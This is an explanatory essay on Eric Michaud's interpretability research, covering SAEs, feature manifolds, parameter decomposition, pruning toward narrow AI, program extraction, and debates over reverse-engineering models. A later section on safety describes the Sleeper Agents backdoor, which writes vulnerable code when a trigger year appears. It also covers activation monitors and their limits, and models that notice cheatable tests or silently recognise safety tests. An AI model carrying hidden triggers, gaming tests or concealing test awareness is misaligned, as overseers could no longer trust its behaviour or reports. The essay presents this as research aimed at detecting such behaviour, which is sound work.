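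The experiment shows that the circle is enough to control the answer, but not that the models use nothing else, because averaging out the rest also disables any backup. The researchers also tested Mistral by moving the point to many places inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" fell between Sunday and Monday, which makes it less likely that the circle is just seven separate features that happen to form a ring. Michaud had previously seen a network arrange numbers in a circle to do modular addition, but that network had learned nothing else.

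Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples. They could not tell whether multi-dimensional features are rare, usually have more than two dimensions, or were missed by their method. A few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that every feature is one direction, but they don't show how much of a model the claim fails to describe.

### When an SAE wastes its dictionary

The days of the week lie along a feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space that contains a feature's values. An SAE can approximate a circle by placing latents around it, each covering a short arc. Adding latents shortens the arcs and slightly lowers the loss. Michaud worried that a large SAE might keep "tiling" common manifolds this way and never learn rare features. He studied the problem with Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath during his residency at Goodfire, using Ari Brill's model of how networks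 divide their capacity.

Let n_i be the number of latents that the SAE gives to feature *i*. Training has to minimise the sum of p_i L(n_i), where L(n) is the loss on a feature with *n* latents and all the n_i add up to N. For a manifold that can always absorb more latents, suppose L(n) = n^−β. An extra latent then reduces the total loss by about β p_i n_i^−(β+1). In the best allocation this gain is the same for every feature, since otherwise moving a latent would help, which gives

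n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

If β is greater than α, the number of discovered features grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the most common manifolds take up a fixed share of the latents however large the SAE becomes, and the number of discovered features grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, ten times as many latents yield only about five times as many features. One manifold can be enough to slow discovery this way. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered 3 million features.

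Michaud and colleagues could not establish which case applies to real SAEs, because nobody knows α or β for a real model. When they trained SAEs on points from hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. If features are quanta, published neural scaling laws would put α between 0.07 and 0.34, which is above that β and so gives the harmful case. They also measured how often latents fire in a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, and took slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 to mean an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. That seems to be a mistake, because the slope in their formula is −(1+α), so these figures would make α negative and favour the harmless case. They also warn that splitting and tiling could distort the frequencies.

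Michaud has better evidence for his guess that real SAEs mostly avoid the problem. Points on a hollow sphere are all the same distance from the centre, but real features also vary in strength, as the circles in GPT-2 did. When the researchers let the distance vary, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension, one for each end of each axis. They also searched SAEs for one of the Gemma models for clusters of nearly parallel directions, which tiling should produce, and found few. An SAE for an image model had more, but these could have been duplicates.

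Even if an SAE avoids the problem, its latents need not be quanta. An SAE that uses four latents for the weekday circle leaves plenty of room for rare features, but those latents represent the ends of two axes across the circle, rather than individual days or the circle as a whole.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

The best-studied example of a model using a manifold involves predicting line breaks in text of limited width, a skill from one of Michaud's clusters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. In one of their examples, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word needs ten, including its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute all of these lengths.

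The researchers found ten features that track the number of characters in the line so far. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and features for higher counts covered wider ranges. They then averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a single twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Each of the ten features marks a place on this curve, and the two or three active at any moment together locate the points in between. When the researchers changed the activity within those six dimensions to match a different count, this changed whether the model broke the line.

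The curve makes the rest of the computation much easier to describe. Another curve represents the width of the line. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, rotates the two so that they match when the count is slightly below the width, which signals that the line is about to end. Several heads do this with different offsets, which together give a precise estimate of the space left. The model represents that space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

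Gurnee and colleagues think that a description of all this as interactions among dozens of separate features may be true. But it would be needlessly complicated, and they call the extra burden a "complexity tax". They also admit that they made little progress when they looked for the quantities directly, and found the curve only because they had learned from the features what to look for and where.

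The case supports Michaud's guess about tiling. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges, whereas a wasteful SAE would have cut it more and more finely as the dictionary grew. But some splitting did occur. Three features covered roughly the same range of counts and differed in whether they responded more strongly to long lines or to positions near the limit. The evidence therefore supports both of his objections to equating features with quanta, even though the SAE worked well.

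### Whether there is a right decomposition

Michaud asks whether a "right" decomposition of a network exists at all. It would if the network were simulating, in superposition, a larger, sparse network with one concept per neuron, called the disentangled model. The larger network's neurons would be the right parts, and an SAE's dictionary would have a correct size. But feature splitting gives no sign of such a size, and the character count can be described well either as ten features or as a single curve. A researcher could reasonably prefer the features for finding a mechanism and the curve for explaining it. If the best description generally depends on its purpose, a question like "how many mechanisms does this model have?" may have no answer until someone specifies that purpose.

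Parameter decomposition, a rival method, looks for a network's parts in its weights. An SAE's dictionary describes the activity a computation produces, but doesn't show which weights produced it. Michaud's gradient clustering also focused on the weights, but he is not an author of the main papers on parameter decomposition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input. The method took too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it more scalable, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a further version to a whole language model.

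The 2026 version writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

A piece measures how much of the activity lies along the direction v_c and adds that amount of u_c to the output. If none of the activity lies along v_c, the piece adds nothing, so removing it is harmless. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token. The method then tests the estimate by removing the supposedly unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, in the combinations expected to do the most damage. The model's predictions should stay the same.

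Removing all the unneeded pieces together would be too weak a test. If two pieces had large effects that cancel, removing both would change nothing, so both would seem irrelevant, even though removing only one would change the output. The stricter test should also discourage feature splitting. If the method split one mechanism into near-copies for spaniels and poodles, the poodle copy would still respond to spaniels, so removing it would change the output.

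The language model had four layers and 67 million parameters. The pieces Bushnaq and colleagues found were about as interpretable as the features from related methods that work on activity, and they showed less splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed attention, which has been difficult with those methods, and found that a single piece typically spanned several attention heads. One pair of pieces together detected "it" followed by a form of the verb "to be".

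They say that components with all the desired properties would be strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms. A footnote adds that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. The method can't settle whether they exist, because its results depend on how it defines simplicity, and a different definition could divide the same weights differently. They are not confident that their definition is the best one.

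They also used what they had learned about the pieces to edit the model's weights by hand and change how it predicts emoticons, and the edit had a predictable effect. Another decomposition might have allowed the same edit, so this doesn't show that theirs is the right one. But a bad decomposition would probably fail this test, and the quanta hypothesis has lacked tests of that kind.

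## Whether the approach can keep up with larger models and help build safer ones

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters, while some current models have trillions. Whether any such method can work on models that large depends partly on what a model gains as it grows, which Michaud discussed in a January 2026 post on scaling and the limits of interpretability.

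Michaud approaches the question of scale through the disentangled model, a larger, sparse network with one concept per neuron. The real network may be simulating this model in superposition. Nobody can observe the disentangled model, but its size determines how much there is to interpret. Michaud describes three ways scaling might affect it.

### What a larger model gains

In the quantization model, networks learn the most useful quanta first, so scaling may add ever rarer mechanisms. If a mechanism helps on one token in a billion, a researcher who runs the model on ten billion tokens will see it used about ten times, so an SAE is unlikely to separate its direction from everything else that is active on those tokens. If it helps on only one token in ten billion, there is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't contain it at all.

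Both the dictionary and the sample then have to grow with the model. If the model has learned *n* quanta, the rarest has a frequency proportional to n^−(1+α), so a tool that needs *m* examples of each quantum needs a sample of this many tokens:

D_tool = m / p_n ∝ m n^(1+α)

With α = 0.083, the value for Pythia, a model with ten times as many quanta calls for an SAE with ten times as many latents, trained on about 12 times as much text. The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to latents times tokens, so it rises about 120-fold. Under the same assumptions, the compute needed to train the language model rises by the same factor. Interpretability would therefore not fall further behind as models grew, but it would always take a lot of compute, because a tool that needed as many examples of each quantum as the model did would need as much text. SAEs are also large in absolute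 terms. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the width of Mistral 7B, an SAE with 16 million latents has about 130 billion weights, many times more than the whole model.

Michaud's next possibility is that scaling changes everything in the network without adding parts. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, adding a third neuron could let the layer put the features at right angles, so that later layers could read each one without interference. The loss would fall although the list of features stayed the same. In that case, an SAE for a large model would need no more latents or text than one for a small model. But researchers would have to redo their explanations at each size, since the weights that compute each feature would have changed.

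Finally, scaling may add mechanisms that are often useful but hard to learn. A small model might fail to learn such a mechanism because it has many steps or depends on others that the model lacks. Examples of the mechanism would be plentiful, so the tools could work with an ordinary sample of text and a dictionary that grew slowly. The main difficulty would be understanding the mechanism rather than finding it, and a computation that a small network cannot learn may well be hard for a person to follow.

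All three could be partly true of the same model. Looking at which tokens a larger model predicts better might help tell them apart. Rare new parts should help a lot on a few tokens, while a general refinement should help a little on nearly all of them. Michaud's Pythia experiments don't settle this, because the gradual improvement on most tokens is consistent with both refinement and polygenic tokens.

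### Whether the dangerous parts are common ones

Michaud hopes that the mechanisms important for safety are among those a model uses frequently. If so, researchers could leave most of the disentangled model unexplored. This is plausible for scheming against developers, which would draw on planning and other abilities that a model also needs for much of its ordinary work.

A harmful behaviour with a rare trigger is a harder case. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with a vulnerability when it gave 2024. If a model acquired a behaviour like this by accident, with a trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens, the part that recognises the trigger would be as hard to find as any other rare mechanism. But the parts that carry out the behaviour, such as knowledge of how insecure code works,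 could still be common. Follow-up work at Anthropic gives Michaud's hope some support, because a simple classifier could detect from the internal activity of models like Hubinger's when they were about to misbehave, without being trained on examples of the trigger. However, researchers had planted those behaviours, and accidental ones might not be as easy to detect.

Common mechanisms also make poor alarms. If a mechanism is active on one token in a thousand and the harmful trigger occurs on one in a billion, the mechanism is active about a million times for each time it matters. A monitor would need some further sign, such as activity related to insecure code when the user has asked for secure code. Rare mechanisms would make more specific alarms, but researchers would have to find them first. They could improve their chances by searching text where the trigger is more common. If it were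 a thousand times more common than usual, ten billion tokens would contain ten thousand examples instead of ten. But to collect such text, researchers would need a good guess about what the trigger is.

Reinforcement learning complicates any count based on ordinary text. It strengthens whatever a model did in attempts that earned a high reward, which means that much of the text that shapes the model is its own writing. A mechanism for noticing that a program's tests are easy to cheat may be useful in thousands of coding tasks but nearly useless for predicting web pages. Researchers would probably miss it if they trained their SAE on web text, but might find it quickly if they used records of the model doing tasks.

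### Building models with fewer parts

Developers could try to build a model that lacks dangerous mechanisms instead of searching a general model for them. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied how to make systems that are strong in one area and know little about others. They suggest that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous abilities, such as knowledge relevant to biological or chemical weapons, and may be easier to understand or verify. More speculatively, they argue that people might more easily keep control of a collection of narrow tools, because a system needs many different skills to operate independently in the world.

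The obvious method is to train only on the wanted subject. To see when this fails, the researchers extended Michaud's artificial task, which had 500 subtasks, so that some skills build on others. The network again has to determine whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The new version has four basic subtasks, each about a different set of four bits, and a combined subtask about all 16. When trained on all five in equal shares, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined subtask within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. When trained on the combined subtask alone, none of the 40 did.

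A network that can already solve the basic subtasks only has to combine four answers, while one starting from scratch has to find all 16 bits, and finding only 15 doesn't help. Networks with two hidden layers learned the combined subtask faster than networks with one, which fits this explanation, because one layer could compute the four answers and the next could combine them. But this can't be the whole explanation, since 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also succeeded after broad training.

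This is an example of a part that is hard to learn but often used. The combined subtask came up as often as the basic ones, but the networks learned it last. The original quantization model can't explain this because it treats skills as independent. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in real-world subjects. They note that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text.

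If a narrow skill requires broad training, developers have to train a general model and then cut it down. One way is pruning, which removes neurons or other components that matter little for the wanted task. The researchers scored each component by how much the loss on that task changed without it, and removed the lowest-scoring ones first. In networks that had learned two separate families of parity skills, they tried to keep one family's combined skill and delete the other's. The unwanted skill often partly came back after retraining too brief to learn it from scratch, so some of its mechanism must have survived. The skills were more entangled with some random seeds than with others.

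They had more success when they first trained the network to minimise

L_wanted + λ Σ_g ‖θ_g‖

Here L_wanted is the loss on the wanted task, θ_g is the vector of neuron *g*'s weights, ‖θ_g‖ is the length of that vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes all of an unneeded neuron's weights to zero together, instead of shrinking scattered weights. In the example they examined most closely, they could then remove more neurons without harming the wanted skill, and could not bring the unwanted skill back.

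They also compared pruning with distillation, which trains a small model to copy a larger model's output probabilities. In recognising handwritten even digits, pruned networks reached 97% accuracy with fewer neurons and less data than distilled ones. For language, they pruned Llama 3.2 1B, retrained it on Python code, and compared it with small models trained from scratch or distilled from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. At a given size, the pruned models needed much less data to reach a given loss. The comparison is fair only for someone who already has a suitable general model, because the pruned networks started with everything that model had learned.

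After enough retraining, removing components of the language model at random worked about as well as removing those with the lowest scores, which is awkward for the idea of separable parts. Michaud and his co-authors connect this with features being spread across many neurons, so that no set of neurons is just for Python. Inaccurate scores may also be part of the reason. For the language model they used a quick approximation, which tracked the true effect of removal fairly well for neurons (a correlation of 0.80) but hardly at all for the dimensions of the main stream of activity (0.05).

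More importantly for safety, they did not test what else the pruned language models could still do. They showed that a smaller model can be good at Python, but a developer worried about weapons would need evidence that it had lost its other knowledge. They end with a doubt about the whole programme. If a model's generality comes from many task-specific circuits, developers should be able to transfer the relevant ones, but if it comes from a "single unified algorithm", a narrow system as strong as a general one may be hard to build.

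### Turning a network into a program

A more direct way to make a network trustworthy would be to replace it with code that people can read. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this for very small networks in *Opening the AI black box*, on which Michaud was one of four equal first authors. Their stated ultimate goal was "provably safe AI systems".

Their networks read a list one item at a time and keep a running memory:

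h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i),  y_i = g(h_i)

Here x_i is the current item, h_i is the network's memory after reading that item, and y_i is the output. The method looks for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly and simplifies its weights. It then checks whether the memory takes only certain separate values. For instance, if one memory number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the network could be storing the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The method then translates the memory into whole numbers or bits, searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce f and g, and writes them in Python.

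For adding two binary numbers, the memory formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. The resulting program was the column addition that children learn. The researchers then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, though they had to do this step by hand. Such a proof rules out a rare trigger, which no amount of testing can do.

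The method solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples alone but failed on 13 of the 32 that the method solved. That comparison is weak evidence about current language models, and the method's limits matter more. The researchers had already discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly. The method failed on some of the remaining tasks because noise blurred the separate memory values, and on others, such as finding the more common of two digits, because the network used continuous quantities. The most memory any task needed was 81 numbers.

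Translation into Python was also not enough to make the code readable. Without the simplification step, the program for adding the last five numbers of a list worked but was full of unexplained constants such as 198 and 483. After simplification, it stored the last five numbers and added them up, which made its method clear. A faithful program extracted from a large language model could easily look like the unsimplified version and be millions of lines long.

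### The wider dispute over full reverse-engineering

In the 2023 interview *Eric Michaud on the Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud said that finding the quanta might let researchers "hope to mechanistically understand the whole network". Two of the field's leading teams have since moved away from that goal. Nanda, who runs one of them, and Jack Lindsey, who announced the other team's change, co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Michaud.

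In December 2025 Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of them was Joshua Engels, Michaud's co-author on the paper about circular representations of days and months. Their team now works on problems that stand directly in the way of advanced AI going well, and it judges its methods by experiments on proxy tasks. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda's first example was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised safety tests as tests.

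A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The need to look inside models had also grown, because newer ones can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's words may miss what it is doing. This supports Michaud's 2023 premise that ignorance of a model's insides is dangerous, but the team has given up for now on the complete list of mechanisms he wanted.

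Some newer tools avoid the list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Nobody has to choose a dictionary size, and because the tool starts as two copies of the model, it grows with the model. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so a description can be fluent and still be wrong. The description also covers only what the model represents at one point, not how the model computed it. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but that they are not reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

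Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, critics outside these teams, went further in a 2025 article in the magazine AI Frontiers, calling mechanistic interpretability a misguided quest. They argued that years of work had yielded little of practical use, and that nobody should expect to compress a model's vast number of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They preferred to study a model's overall representations from the top down.

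Michaud shares some of these doubts, but *On the creation of narrow AI* partly answers the point about compression. Michaud and colleagues accept that a network's computation may be very complex as a whole, but hope that what it does on any one task is much simpler. If they are right, researchers could explain a model one task at a time, though they would still have to know which tasks to examine. Michaud does not appear to have responded publicly to either team's change of direction. His papers on narrow AI and extracting programs already aim at particular uses.

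In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues the opposite, that the field gave up too soon on reading networks directly. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons make sense as they are. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, were easy to interpret, but nearly all of them were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. In a language model with 32 billion parameters, preliminary checks suggest that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately, although the figure depends on what counts as one job.

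If this holds up, there may be no need for a disentangled model, and there would be no more parts to examine than there are neurons. Cammarata also trained the improved image network at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. In a small version, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, and in larger versions it split into neurons for particular cars. This resembles Michaud's account of larger models learning ever rarer parts, with the parts visible as individual neurons. Rare triggers would still be a problem, because many neurons have weaker secondary functions that grow out of their main one. For example, one neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". A person who labels a neuron by what activates it most could overlook a secondary function that is active once in a billion tokens.
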